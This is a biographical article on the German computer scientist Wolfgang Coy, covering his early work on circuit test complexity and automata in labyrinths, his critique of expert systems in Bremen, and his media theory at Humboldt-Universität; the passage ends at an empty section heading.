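# Wolfgang Coy: a German computer scientist's career from Darmstadt to Bremen and Humboldt-Universität Berlin

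## Training and early research, to 1979

Wolfgang Coy, born on 3 November 1947, is a German computer scientist who began with theorems about circuits and mazes and became a leading figure in *Informatik und Gesellschaft* ("informatics and society", or I&G), the field that studies how computing and society shape each other. *Informatik* is the German name for computer science as a university discipline; Coy's English texts call it "informatics". He was professor in Bremen from 1979 to 1996 and then at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin until he retired in 2013. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a Bremen colleague, counts him among a small circle of scholars who criticise the social effects of computing and also understand the technology. This judgement calls for some caution, because Kreowski is a friend and made it in a prize speech, *Laudatio anlässlich der Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2018 an Wolfgang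 Coy* (2018), for FIfF, an association of computing professionals for peace and social responsibility. Coy's technical understanding is easy to check, though, because he spent the 1970s publishing in theoretical computer science. He trained while West German universities were still establishing the discipline, which he later criticised.

### Informatik at Darmstadt

Coy studied electrical engineering, mathematics and philosophy at the Technische Hochschule Darmstadt, now the Technische Universität. For most of his time there, Darmstadt had no course in Informatik (computer science). The university's anniversary volume, *Informatik 30 Jahre an deutschen Hochschulen* (2002), gives the chronology. A senate commission began planning a course in 1968, the year the American computing society ACM proposed a computer science curriculum for universities. The first 40 students signed up before the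 new department existed, and their student cards still listed electrical engineering as their subject. The department held its first meeting on 15 May 1972, with four professors. That August it started up its own computer, a Siemens machine that filled a large hall and had 256 kilobytes of main memory, shared by all users.

Other universities were only a little ahead. Helmut Böhme, a former president of the Darmstadt university, recalls in the same volume that Munich had offered lectures within its mathematics institute since the winter of 1967/68, and that Karlsruhe had started the first full course in 1969/70. When Darmstadt's department opened, seven universities had a total of 1,100 Informatik students. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the main computing society in the German-speaking countries, had been founded only in 1969. Federal funding for the new departments ran out in 1976,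 and Darmstadt kept Informatik going by giving it posts that had fallen vacant in other departments.

It was also unclear what kind of subject Informatik was. Böhme collects some of the attempts to define it. The computer pioneer Heinz Zemanek spoke in 1971 of engineers for abstract objects, and in 1974 F. L. Bauer called Informatik an "engineering humanity" because its products are formal structures, made of neither matter nor energy. In their textbook, Bauer and his colleague Goos defined Informatik only by listing its research topics and lecture courses. Böhme then quotes Coy's own verdict that university Informatik was an accidental selection of topics, nevertheless wanted for reasons of science policy. On that view, the field could have had different boundaries, which is a reason to keep asking what it left out.

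Theoretical computer science was the part of the new subject closest to mathematics. It uses proofs to determine what machines can compute and how much time, how much memory or how many parts they need. One such problem is how many tests a chip with 64 inputs needs. I&G deals with questions that require law, economics and ethics as well as engineering, such as who is responsible if the manufacturer skips those tests and the chip fails in use. Rainer Rehak, once a student assistant to Coy, wrote in the journal of FIfF (2012) that I&G should explain to society what the technology can and cannot do, and explain to computer scientists how their products are bound up with society. I&G became a separate academic field after Coy's student years.

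### The cost of testing a circuit

Coy received his diploma in 1972, the year the department opened. The degree was *Diplomingenieur der Mathematik* (Dipl.-Ing. math.), an engineer's title for a mathematician, which Kreowski calls rare. Coy received his doctorate in 1975. In his CV he describes the dissertation as being on the complexity of hardware tests. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Wolfgang Coy* gives the German title, *Die Testkomplexität von Schaltkreisen* ("The Test Complexity of Circuits"), and lists Hermann K.-G. Walter as the advisor. A Professor Walter was one of the department's four founders. The sources differ on the type of doctorate, which the Genealogy Project lists as Dr.-Ing. (engineering) and Kreowski as Dr. rer. nat. (natural sciences).

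The title refers to the practical problem of finding out whether a manufactured circuit works. The tester can only apply signals to the inputs and read the output. A circuit with n inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2^n input patterns. With 3 inputs, the tester can try all 8 patterns. With 64 inputs, there are about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying a billion per second would take more than 580 years. The tester therefore needs a short list of patterns that will still expose every fault of a specified kind.

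The usual kind is the "stuck-at" fault, in which one line in the circuit stays at 0 or at 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. For example, in a small circuit with inputs a, b and c, an AND gate combines a and b into an inner line x, which is 1 only if both are 1. An OR gate combines x and c into the output, which is 1 if at least one of them is. If x is stuck at 0, the tester must choose inputs for which x should be 1 (a = b = 1) and the error reaches the output (c = 0, because with c = 1 the output is 1 anyway). Only one of the eight input patterns, 110, meets both conditions.

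The circuit has five lines (a, b, c, x and the output) and therefore ten single stuck-at faults. Four patterns catch them all:

| Pattern (a b c) | Correct output | Faults that change the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 | 1 | a, b, x or output stuck at 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | a, c, x or output stuck at 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 | b, c, x or output stuck at 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | c or output stuck at 0 |

Three patterns would be too few. Only 110 detects input a stuck at 0, only 010 detects a stuck at 1, and only 100 detects b stuck at 1. All three set c to 0, so none can detect c stuck at 0.

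Using four patterns instead of eight saves little work, but the saving grows quickly with size. A single AND gate with n inputs needs n + 1 tests: one with every input at 1, and n with a single input at 0. With 20 inputs, that is 21 tests out of 1,048,576 possible patterns. Other circuits are much harder to test, and two circuits that compute the same function can need different numbers of tests. The number of tests a circuit needs is called its "test complexity", and an engineer can try to keep it low from the start when choosing a design.

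Coy worked on this from the design side. The database listing *Wolfgang Coy* includes a 1974 paper on realising arbitrary switching functions with a linear number of tests (one that grows in proportion to the size of the problem) and two German papers from 1976 on building circuits that are easy to test. The most concrete result is in Coy (1979), *On the Design of Easily Testable Iterative Systems of Combinational Cells*. An iterative system is a row of identical cells, each of which passes a signal (its "state") to the next, as in a circuit that adds two binary numbers digit by digit and hands on the carry. Coy gave a design procedure that keeps the number of tests the same however long the row is. For cells that accept M different input words and N different states, the designer sets aside one input word and two states for testing, and builds the cells from AND gates feeding exclusive-or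 gates. Then log2(M × N) + 6 tests are enough to find any single stuck-at fault. With M = 4 and N = 4, that makes 10 tests.

The exclusive-or gates matter because their output changes whenever exactly one input changes, whereas an OR gate can hide an error, as c = 1 did above. The method requires the set-aside word and states, plus a prescribed way of building the cells. Coy also gave a weaker condition that drops the prescribed construction and still makes faults on the lines into, out of and between the cells easy to find. Some years earlier, at the GI's 1975 conference in Dortmund, he had spoken on circuits testable with O(log(MN)) tests, a number that grows like this logarithm. He received his doctorate the same year.

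A short companion paper dealt with several faults at once. This is a far bigger problem because every line may be sound, stuck at 0 or stuck at 1, so even the five-line circuit above has 3^5 − 1 = 242 faulty conditions. Several fast methods for finding tests were said to produce a "near-minimal" number of them. Latino and Bredeson (1974), in *Comments on "Cause-Effect Analysis for Multiple Fault Detection in Combinational Networks"*, had already objected that one such method, by Bossen and Hong, need not do so. Coy (1980), in *A Remark on the Nonminimality of Certain Multiple Fault Detection Algorithms*, showed that for some circuits this method, and another by Yang and Yau, may produce a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, where a linear number would do. The term "near-minimal" was therefore wrong, since this gap widens without limit as circuits grow.

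### Automata in labyrinths

In these years Coy also studied a more playful question, from the work of the mathematician Lothar Budach: what help does a finite automaton need to escape from a labyrinth, and when must it fail? He spoke at a conference on the foundations of computation in Poznań and nearby Kórnik, Poland, in September 1977, and the proceedings contain his paper, Coy (1977), *Automata in Labyrinths*. A second paper, "Of Mice and Maze", came out in 1978. Kreowski, who was drawn to the same question, was also at the conference. He thinks they may have first met there, though it could have been at another meeting a year earlier.

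In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott define a finite automaton as a machine with only a finite number of internal states for memory. The labyrinth is a chessboard with some squares blocked. The machine stands on one square, detects which neighbouring squares are free, and moves north, south, east or west by a fixed rule that depends only on its state and what it detects.

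The weakness shows up even on an endless board with no obstacles. Every square looks the same, so the machine's next move depends only on its state. A machine with 50 states must return to an earlier state within 50 moves, and from then on it repeats the same moves forever. It either goes round in a loop or drifts off in one direction, and never reaches the rest of the board. A person would walk in a widening spiral, but that requires counting ever longer sides, and a machine with 50 states can't count without limit.

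Budach proved in an 89-page article that the same weakness is fatal in real labyrinths, even though their walls offer landmarks. As Ilcinkas (2004) puts the result in *Graph Exploration by Automata*, there is no universal finite automaton for labyrinths, which means that for every machine there is some labyrinth it cannot search. No single labyrinth defeats all machines, because someone could build a bigger machine to search it, but another labyrinth would defeat that bigger machine.

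Kreowski recalls that Coy's automata used two devices to find their way out, Ariadne's thread from the Greek myth and the pebbles that Hansel drops in the fairy tale. FIfF printed these personal recollections together with Coy's speech *Kein Problem! Alles klar, oder …?* (Coy 2018).

The machine can unroll the thread as it moves, trying the four directions in a fixed order and treating any square where the thread already lies as blocked. If no direction is left, it winds the thread back one square and tries the next direction there. Because the thread records the whole route, however long, the machine needs to remember only the direction of its last move. In a finite labyrinth, this rule takes the machine along every route that never crosses itself, and therefore to every square it can reach, though this may take a very long time.

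Each pebble marks only a single square, but the distance between two pebbles can stand for a number. The machine can add one to that number by pushing a pebble one square further, so it can count beyond its own number of states. In 1978, Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed that a single machine with two pebbles can search every labyrinth, and that two machines working together can also do it. Hoffmann showed that one pebble is not enough in *One pebble does not suffice to search plane labyrinths*, a 1981 paper at a later conference in the series where Coy had spoken.

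Other people proved these theorems, which illustrate the kind of problem Coy was working on in 1977 and 1978. In both of his subjects, the problem is to determine exactly how much can be learned about a system through limited access to it (a few pins on a chip, or the squares next to the machine), and how much effort that takes.

### What he took with him

Besides Darmstadt, Coy's CV lists undated posts at the universities of Dortmund, Kaiserslautern and Paris VI. He gave Dortmund as his address on the May 1979 circuit paper, and both Dortmund and Bremen on the 1980 paper.

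The 2018 speech, on how to teach ethics to computer scientists, is the best evidence of what the theoretical years meant for Coy's later criticism. In it he goes through the history of formal reasoning as someone trained in it. Leibniz hoped that two people in a dispute could sit down and calculate who was right. David Hilbert wanted an axiomatic foundation for arithmetic, and Kurt Gödel showed that a system of axioms for arithmetic can be free of contradiction or complete, but not both. Coy objects instead that this whole way of thinking is "monological", because a mathematician can carry out a proof alone and nobody else's opinion has any bearing on it. An ethical conflict involves people who disagree and still want a solution, so they have to talk. Coy still insists that arguments in such a conversation must be logically sound as a starting point.

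Coy was looking back at seventy, so his remarks aren't evidence of what he thought in 1975. The only source for his views in the 1970s is Kreowski, who recalls that the two of them soon discovered they both found the German academic system, including Informatik, full of professorial arrogance and technocratic narrowness. If he remembers correctly, Coy was already critical before he went to Bremen. Coy changed subject later, partly, Kreowski says, because Bremen's new Informatik course had very few professors and somebody had to teach the rest of the field.

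## Professor in Bremen, 1979 to 1996

Coy went to Bremen in 1979 as one of the university's first professors of Informatik. With few colleagues to share the teaching, he wrote a general textbook on computer architecture, *Aufbau und Arbeitsweise von Rechenanlagen* (1988, second edition 1992). Kreowski's prize speech for FIfF lists six books from Coy's Bremen years, and the textbook is the only conventional one. The other five deal in some way with what computers are for and what people wrongly expect of them.

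### Compulsory projects and compulsory I&G

The Bremen degree went beyond the usual canon in several ways. Students had to take I&G, sit examinations throughout the degree, and do project work, in which a group spends a long stretch of the degree on one larger task. The professors leaned towards practical and applied Informatik and wanted both teaching and research to cross disciplines. The I&G requirement probably mattered most for Coy's later field, since an optional course on the social effects of computing mostly reaches students who already care about them. Kreowski says that these features have lasted and that some of them caught on elsewhere. He helped to build the programme, so he knows it well but also has reason to be proud of it.

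Kreowski arrived in Bremen in 1982. In his birthday tribute to Coy, published in *Informatik und Gesellschaft in …*, a 2012 issue of the journal FIfF-Kommunikation, he recalls that the two of them and Frieder Nake, a pioneer of computer art, soon formed an informal triumvirate that took common positions on the new degree and on university politics. He writes that their colleagues viewed them with suspicion and even a little fear, because professors hardly ever worked together unless there was loot to share.

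The three agreed that all computer scientists are responsible for the effects of their work and should bring this into their own teaching. They also wanted I&G to have its own professor, which was sensible because a topic that everyone is expected to teach can easily end up with no one researching it. Bremen had such a professorship for a long time, but the university left it vacant when its last holder, Jürgen Friedrich, retired. In 2008 the Academic Senate cut the number of Informatik professorships from 20 to 16 to save money and named the fields that would lose theirs, including I&G. Kreowski says the Senate had no authority to choose the fields. The department protested weakly and was told it could convert another post, but there was never a majority for doing so. Kreowski seems to resent most that the professorship disappeared without any of its opponents in the department having to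 say they wanted it gone.

By Kreowski's account of 2018, I&G was still a compulsory subject at Bremen. The university had kept the course and given up the chair.

### BIGLab

Coy's main organisational project was BIGLab (*Bildverarbeitungs- und Grafiklabor*), a laboratory for image processing and graphics. Coy had by then specialised in image processing, while Nake covered computer graphics and Kreowski worked on generating pictures by formal rules, much as a grammar generates sentences. Their three groups began meeting in autumn 1987. Kreowski gives BIGLab's founding year as 1989 in one text and 1990 in the other. Its three printed reports cover 1989 to 1994, so the joint work may have started before the formal founding.

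In the 2018 speech, Kreowski praises BIGLab for its regular exchange about teaching and research and its lovingly designed reports. He says that, unlike so many institutes, it was no *Beutegemeinschaft*, a gang held together by its loot. His 2012 assessment in FIfF-Kommunikation was more sober. BIGLab had three professors, ten research staff (five of them externally funded) and three scholarship holders, and it proved short-lived. He wrote that its scientific results went little beyond what the three groups would probably have achieved anyway, that it raised only modest outside funding, and that it left some of its opportunities unused.

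The earlier verdict deserves more weight, because a prize speech is no place for such admissions and Kreowski was judging his own work as well as Coy's. But according to both texts, BIGLab did have one real effect. It was the first official institute in Bremen's Informatik. Other professors had wanted their own institutes but assumed their colleagues would block them, and Coy's success proved them wrong. By 2012 Bremen's Informatik had several institutes, hundreds of research staff and, in Kreowski's words, an almost unbelievably high income from outside funding. In his 2018 speech, Kreowski complains bitterly about academics who manage research instead of doing it and chase outside money, though Coy's example had made it easier for them too.

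### From robots to expert systems

Coy published his first book of criticism, *Industrieroboter. Zur Archäologie der Zweiten Schöpfung* ("Industrial Robots: On the Archaeology of the Second Creation", 1985), well before BIGLab. The essay of about 160 pages, from the Berlin publisher Rotbuch, treats the factory robot as a late result of technical efforts that go back to the Renaissance, which Coy groups as a "second creation". In the third part, he attacks strong AI, the idea that a suitably built machine would really think. Kreowski told his audience in 2018 that Coy had exposed these hopes as illusions, and that the book should be required reading again.

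It is harder to say how a specialist in circuits came to write such a book. Some evidence comes from *Zeit und Verstehen* (Booss-Bavnbek, 2012), a short memoir by a friend from Roskilde in Denmark who met Coy around 1980. The two talked on long walks in search of mushrooms, or for an hour or two at Bremen station between trains. Coy liked to discuss large works he had thought about for a long time, such as all three volumes of Marx's *Capital*, in the little blue East German edition. So he was reading well outside his field in the early Bremen years, though the memoir can't show which reading led to which book.

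By the end of the decade he was directing his criticism more specifically at AI. In 1989 he wrote the afterword to the German edition of a book by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued that AI rested on a mistaken idea of human understanding. In November of that year he and Lena Bonsiepen published the 209-page *Erfahrung und Berechnung* ("Experience and Calculation") on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. It examined the technology from its basic concepts to its effects on skilled work (Coy and Bonsiepen, 1989).

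In the 1980s, governments around the world declared AI a key technology, and expert systems were supposed to prove it. West Germany set up AI research centres and made AI a university subject. A commission of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, picked expert systems in manufacturing and medicine as a test case for assessing the effects of new technology.

### The argument against expert systems

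Take an invented case. A factory has a cooling pump, and a fitter has looked after it for twenty years. A "knowledge engineer" interviews her and writes down a rule:

*If the pump is running, and the outlet pressure is below 2 bar, and the filter has been in use for more than six months, then the filter is blocked and needs replacing.*

One night the pump is running, the gauge reads 1.4 bar and the filter is nine months old. All three conditions hold, so the program recommends a new filter. The rule is useful here because it links these facts to a conclusion that a trainee can apply at three in the morning.

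On a Monday in January the readings are the same, but this time the fitter is there. The pump sounds normal to her, and she remembers that this gauge tends to stick after a cold weekend. She taps it, and the reading jumps to 2.6 bar. The filter is fine. The rule didn't include sound or weather, and she hadn't mentioned them in the interview because she only thinks of them when she is standing in front of the pump.

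The knowledge engineer can add a condition about the gauge, but the critics' argument starts from the fact that there is always another condition to add. *Künstliche Intelligenz im Härtetest der kommerziellen Praxis* (Frederichs and Rader 1993) sets out this argument, drawing on Coy and Bonsiepen among others, before reporting on interviews with commercial developers. The argument is based on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. Expertise grows over many years of practice, and the better people get, the less of what they do they can put into words. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus went further and doubted that top performers use rules at all. If they are right, the fitter has no rules to give in the interview, so she makes some up to be helpful.

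The next difficulty is maintenance. The possible combinations of conditions multiply as fast as the input patterns of Coy's circuits, but a chip tester can work from a list of possible faults, and nobody has a list of everything that can go wrong around a pump. The best-known program to suffer from this was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment used to configure its machines. It was at first the industry's showpiece and was later called an "unmaintainable dinosaur". Coy and Bonsiepen discussed its rise and fall in a separate excursus.

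They also objected to the word "knowledge", because an expert system manipulates strings of characters, which become knowledge only when people use them and give them a meaning. If someone replaced "filter blocked" with "X17" throughout the pump program, it would draw the same conclusions, and only the fitter would notice a difference. Similarly, the "explanation" that such programs offered was usually just a list of the rules they had applied. A user could see from it how the program reached "filter blocked", but not whether the filter was blocked.

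Winograd and Flores added that people often solve a problem by changing it. Somebody whose car has broken down may first ask how to repair it and then realise that the real question is how to get to work, whereas an expert system for car repair deals only with the repair.

Besides the philosophical questions, Coy and Bonsiepen examined surveys of how many companies really used expert systems, as well as market forecasts, under the heading "Vom Elend der Prognosen" ("On the misery of forecasts"). Frederichs and Rader cite them for the finding that the predicted commercial success had not come about. Coy and Bonsiepen also discussed what happens to responsibility when a program makes the diagnosis, and what the state should do about research funding, training and the law. More constructively, the book considers how companies could build expert systems into their ordinary software, and how employees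 could use them as tools under their own control.

Many developers responded by promising to stay within narrow, stable fields. This worked up to a point, though one such system in the car industry became unnecessary because its users soon knew what it would recommend. A better reply was that a program doesn't have to imitate experts as long as it does the job, just as a wheel doesn't have to reproduce a leg. That answers much of the argument about tacit knowledge, but it doesn't address upkeep.

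The interviews confirmed a good deal of the criticism. Developers were moving away from systems made only of rules, and they increasingly dropped the explanation component, which had supposedly been indispensable. They were also surprisingly optimistic, while many of their customers still regarded the systems as experiments. Frederichs and Rader attribute the contrast to the fact that part of the benefit lay in the developers' services during and after a project, which customers find harder to show off than an impressive machine. Coy returned to the subject in *Die maschinelle Kunst des Denkens* ("The Mechanical Art of Thinking", 1994), a collection on the prospects and limits of AI that he edited with Günther Cyranek. His own chapter is titled "Expert systems: artificial intelligence on its way to the user?"

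Much of this argument concerned rules that people write by hand. The neural networks behind the leading systems of 2026 instead learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, by adjusting billions of numbers until the output fits, so no expert has to dictate anything. Polanyi may well have been right that the fitter can't put all she knows into words, but what people like her have written and recorded evidently contains enough for a program to learn from. Learned systems now write working software and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. They can also suggest a bus to the driver with the broken car. The critics had good grounds for saying that experts can't write their skill down as rules, but it never followed that a machine couldn't acquire the skill in some other way.

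Other points have held up better. In 1993, some developers were already proposing neural networks as a solution, and Frederichs and Rader warned that nobody could trace analytically what such a network had learned; people could only observe its behavior. Broedner (2023), a German critic of AI, objects that designers arrive at networks like GPT's, which he puts at 175 billion parameters, through experience and trial and error, without a theory. This is a fair complaint about understanding, but it has been a poor guide to what the networks can do. Explanations are still a problem, because a language model's stated reasons for an answer may not be what produced it. Someone also still has to take responsibility when a factory or a hospital acts on that answer. Philosophers can keep debating whether strings mean nothing until people use them, and the older question of whether a machine really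 thinks, but neither point sets a limit on performance.

### "For a theory of informatics!"

The criticism of expert systems led to a larger complaint that if computer scientists could misjudge a technology this badly, perhaps their discipline lacked the concepts for judging it. Coy (1989) raised the issue in *Brauchen wir eine Theorie der Informatik?* ("Do We Need a Theory of Informatics?"), published in the GI's journal *Informatik Spektrum*, and contributed a text with the same title to FIfF's annual conference that year. In *Für eine Theorie der Informatik!*, Coy (1992) called for such a theory.

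The essay came out of a working group that Coy started in late 1988 within the GI's I&G division, with money from the federal research ministry. Dirk Siefkes, a theoretical computer scientist in Berlin, was a member. His *Mein Weg zu einer ökologischen Orientierung in der Informatik* (Siefkes 2012, first published in 1995) explains the reasoning behind the group. Mathematics had given Informatik methods and theories, and theoretical computer science had become a field in its own right. But when people use computers to mechanise mental work, they reorganise the lives of others. Programmers need to understand those changes as they program, and mathematics doesn't describe them.

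A mathematician can prove that a hospital's scheduling program never gives a nurse two shifts at once, and can calculate how its running time grows with the number of staff. The proof doesn't show how the program affects the nurses. A correct program may still make the ward a worse place to work if nurses who used to swap shifts among themselves now need an administrator's permission.

Siefkes also cites Donald Knuth's view that the main task in programming is to make clear to other people what we want the computer to do, and Peter Naur's view that a software system lives in its developers and is dead once they leave. If they are right, even the technical core of informatics involves language, teaching and memory. Siefkes concludes that a theory of informatics needs psychology, sociology, education, literature, linguistics, history and philosophy alongside mathematics.

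Kreowski summarises this long list more tidily in FIfF-Kommunikation. The theory should cover the discipline's concepts and methods, its claim to be a science, the settings in which people use its products, and its effects on society, and it should develop through critical debate. Coy never wanted to discard the mathematics. In *Weder vollständig noch widerspruchsfrei*, a 2002 text reprinted in FIfF's journal (Coy 2018), he calls the mathematical and logical basis of computing a fascinating achievement of the pioneers, but he insists that Informatik is a technical science that grew out of instrument-making as well as numerical mathematics. History is relevant for a similar reason. Soon after he left Bremen, Coy observed in *Defining Discipline* that departments across the world do much the same research, but that the German discipline has its own historical peculiarities.

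His essay appeared in *Sichtweisen der Informatik* ("Ways of Seeing Informatics"), a volume he edited with Nake, Siefkes and four others, which also contains some of the first answers. Arno Rolf wanted Informatik to become a "(tamed)" science of design, and clashed with Walter Volpert over what design should mean. Schefe (1992), in *Theorie oder Aufklärung?* ("Theory or Enlightenment?"), addressed the problem of giving computer scientists' work an ethical foundation. Siefkes defended formal methods against the charge that they are lifeless. He thought a formalism is alive as long as people use it with understanding, and dies only inside the machine. He had first presented this to the group as a choice between fish in schools and fish in cans, which alarmed some listeners and amused others. He also thought people could develop software sensibly only in interdisciplinary projects, and called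 this his utopia.

These people clearly didn't share a theory. The book surveyed the discipline, with chapters on its foundations and culture as well as on work and ethics, and its title allowed everyone to keep their own view. Peter Bittner therefore later wrote of "theories" in the plural. In a manifesto that FIfF-Kommunikation printed in 2012, he remarks that definitions of Informatik had become less readable over thirty years as their writers tried to include each new development.

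Opinions differ on how much the project achieved. Rainer Rehak, Coy's former student assistant, calls the 1992 essay the birth certificate of I&G. In *Riskante Kalküle*, Brigitte Clasen judges that *Sichtweisen der Informatik* had no great effect, and that little came of computer scientists' accusations that their own discipline was unwilling to reflect on its history and its place in society. Both can be right, since Coy's demand gave a small group of people a common project but most of the discipline carried on without it. Several universities created I&G chairs in the early 1990s, and Nake, Rolf and Siefkes revived the search for a theory with three conferences between 2001 and 2003. But many of the chairs, including Bremen's, no longer existed by 2012.

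Coy himself had already begun to treat computers as media. In 1994 he published three essays at Bremen under the title *Computer als Medien* ("Computers as Media"). This approach led to his idea of the "Turing galaxy", a culture shaped by networked computers. He left for Berlin in 1996.

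## The chair at Humboldt-Universität, 1996 to 2013

In Berlin, Coy headed a unit called *Informatik in Bildung und Gesellschaft* ("Informatics in Education and Society"). It handled both I&G and the training of future Informatik teachers, a combination that led to a public argument when he retired.

### Remit, staff and teaching

Coy's group at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin started its 1996 annual report, *Informatik in Bildung und Gesellschaft*, from the spread of computers from the laboratory into factories, then offices and finally homes. Each move had brought Informatik new economic, legal, social and cultural problems. The group planned to study global networks, digital media, and whether people could keep information technology secure and under control.

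Coy's group began with two research staff, a secretary and a vacant post. One of the researchers was Lena Bonsiepen, his co-author on expert systems. By the time of Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Informatik in Bildung & Gesellschaft* (1999), he had eight research staff, five of them externally funded.

Coy gave his inaugural lecture, "Was ist Informatik?" ("What Is Informatics?"), on 7 November 1996. It was one of 19 talks and panel discussions he listed for that year. His audiences included intensive-care doctors in Vienna, metalworkers' union members in Düsseldorf and visitors to an internet café in Bremen. He reused the title for a 2001 chapter, in which he wrote that nobody had yet found a stable definition of informatics.

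Coy also taught courses outside I&G. According to his course list, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Teaching activities*, he gave the two-semester introduction to practical informatics in 1997/98, with exercises and a lab, and also offered seminars on cryptography and models of computability. Other seminars drew on the humanities, including one on the digitisation of time with Thomas Macho, a scholar of culture, and one on pictures with the art historian Horst Bredekamp and the computer scientist Bernd Mahr. His colleague Heidi Schelhowe ran most of the teacher training, including the students' practice in schools.

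Informatik was moving to Adlershof, on the edge of the city, while many of future teachers' other courses stayed in the centre. So from summer 1999, Coy's group held its digital media lectures and exercises in both places at once, linked by video, sound and shared computers. These were the first regular distance lectures in any of the university's science and engineering subjects. The group admitted in its report for 2000, Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Informatik in Bildung & Gesellschaft*, that the technology got in the way, but the course won the dean's new teaching prize, which was based on a student survey.

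### The Turing galaxy

Coy had brought the theme of these lectures from Bremen. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan had used the term "Gutenberg galaxy" for the culture that grew up around printing with movable type. Coy (1997) remarks in *Bildschirmmedium Internet?* that television supposedly threatened this culture, though only "in the Sixties". He thought networked computers were the more serious successor, and named the new culture after Alan Turing.

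Volker Grassmuck's *A Hitchhiker's Guide to the Turing Galaxy* (2012) traces the name "Turing Galaxy" to a talk Coy gave in Hamburg in spring 1993. Grassmuck had worked in Coy's Berlin group, so he knew the material well but wasn't a neutral observer. He points out that Jay David Bolter had made Turing the figurehead of an age in *Turing's Man* (1984). Coy had asked in 1987 whether the "electronic footnote", a link that lets people read in any order, might begin a post-Gutenberg era.

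Turing had asked what it means to compute something. In *Rechnen, Denken, lebenslange Bildung* (2009), Coy compares his answer to a well-behaved schoolchild doing sums with a pencil, an eraser and squared paper. The child looks at one square at a time and follows a fixed rule, which may be to replace the symbol, move one square left or right, or stop. For example, this rule adds one to a binary number:

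*Start at the right. If the square contains 1, write 0 and move left. If it contains 0 or is empty, write 1 and stop.*

To get from 1011 (eleven) to 1100 (twelve), the child changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1. Turing claimed that steps as simple as these are enough for every possible computation.

Printing also works with a fixed set of symbols, but they stay where the printer put them. Turing showed how a machine could read symbols and rewrite them by rule. Coy therefore wrote that Turing had completed Gutenberg's system, and he contrasted the "static" media of print with "dynamically programmable" ones.

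Pictures and sounds can be rewritten in the same way once they are numbers too. The eight binary digits 01000001 stand for the number 65. A text program displays them as the letter A. A picture program can display them as a dark grey dot, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a sound program can treat them as one of the thousands of measurements in a second of music. A computer can store, copy or send the digits without distinguishing between these uses.

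Publishers of books, records and films used to need different factories and different ways of reaching the public. Coy's group used the compact disc as an early example of how digital media changed this on its Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin web page, *Research Areas*, because one technology carried music, computer data and video. People could also combine media in new ways, as in video games. Coy expected each digital medium to be able to take on the properties of all the others.

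Coy had several reasons for calling this a cultural change. In 1987 he already found talk of a second or third industrial revolution vague and preferred Frieder Nake's phrase "machinisation of mental labour". By 1994 he had a stronger argument, based on the spread of the PC. The big computers of earlier decades had stayed inside large companies and administrations, where he saw them as instruments for controlling workers. But manufacturers had built more than a hundred million PCs in the 1980s, and people used them to write, draw and communicate. An industrial revolution changes how people produce things, but Coy expected this one to change perception as well, and with it politics, law and science, over many decades.

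He described the same development in terms of the machine in "Automat – Werkzeug – Medium" ("Automaton, Tool, Medium", 1995). A computer that calculates a company's wages overnight is an automaton because it runs a program without anyone's help. It is a tool when someone uses it to write a letter and decides on every sentence, and a medium when she sends the letter and gets a reply. Coy's group argued that the formal concepts of Informatik came from the automaton, fitted the tool badly, and failed for the medium, because a medium exists only where technology meets social life.

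Grassmuck reports that Coy's main aim was to replace the popular picture of the computer as an automaton, which leads to AI, with that of a medium that organises relations between people. This contrast is weaker now than it was in 1993, because AI systems have been trained on text that people put on the network, and many of those people now use the systems to write to one another.

Hillgärtner (2008) objected to the emphasis on media, arguing in *Das Medium als Werkzeug* ("The Medium as Tool") that media theorists had unfairly devalued the concept of the tool. That is a fair criticism of anyone who says that the computer is a medium instead of a tool, but Coy's group expected the medium to give each person a tool for using information interactively.

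Some of the details were also doubtful. Coy dated the start of the computer's real history as a medium to the release of Apple's Macintosh in January 1984. Grassmuck calls this a "charming idiosyncracy" because Apple's influence on the mass market was mostly indirect. In 1987 Coy also assumed that people would keep reading texts on paper printouts. His larger prediction, that text, sound and pictures would merge in one networked medium, was right.

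### Who may use what

Coy wanted to know what happens to the rules on information when works go online. A library can lend a printed book to one reader at a time, under its own country's copyright law. If it puts the book online, thousands of people in dozens of countries can copy it within minutes. Coy took the term *Wissensordnung* ("knowledge order") from the philosopher Helmut Spinner to describe the rules on who may use, see and profit from information. These include copyright and patents, censorship and press law, academic freedom, and the public's right to use libraries.

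The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project on this from 1996 to spring 2000. Grassmuck and Jörg-Martin Pflüger were its researchers, and the media theorist Friedrich Kittler was among its partners. They wanted to identify the technical causes of a new, global knowledge order and work out a concept of "medium" that fits computer networks. In July 1999 the group helped organise the Wizards of OS, a Berlin congress on free software that drew over 400 people. Free software was a good test case because its developers use copyright to let others copy and change their work.

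A later project on intellectual property dealt with how to balance the claims of authors, publishers and the public. In 2009 Coy and Grassmuck edited the final report of *Arbeit 2.0* ("Work 2.0"), a project on copyright and creative work in the digital world.

Years of joint research with the humanities led to the founding of the Hermann von Helmholtz Centre for Cultural Techniques in 1999. Coy's group was a founding member, alongside art historians, philosophers, mathematicians and others. The centre's first conference, in May, was called "Bild – Schrift – Zahl" ("Image, Script, Number"). A research group of the same name convinced the DFG's reviewers in October 2000 and partly continued the knowledge-order project. In this research group, Coy's staff studied how people use pictures to make arguments.

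Coy, Martin Warnke and Georg Christoph Tholen edited two volumes called *HyperKult* (1997 and 2005) on the history and theory of digital media. Coy and Claus Pias edited *PowerPoint* (2009), on the power and influence of the presentation program.

Coy became director of the computer science institute in July 2000 and also chaired the university senate's media committee. He was dean of the Faculty of Mathematics and Natural Sciences II from 2006 to 2009, according to his profile at the university's Interdisciplinary Laboratory.

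### Coy's reading of Turing

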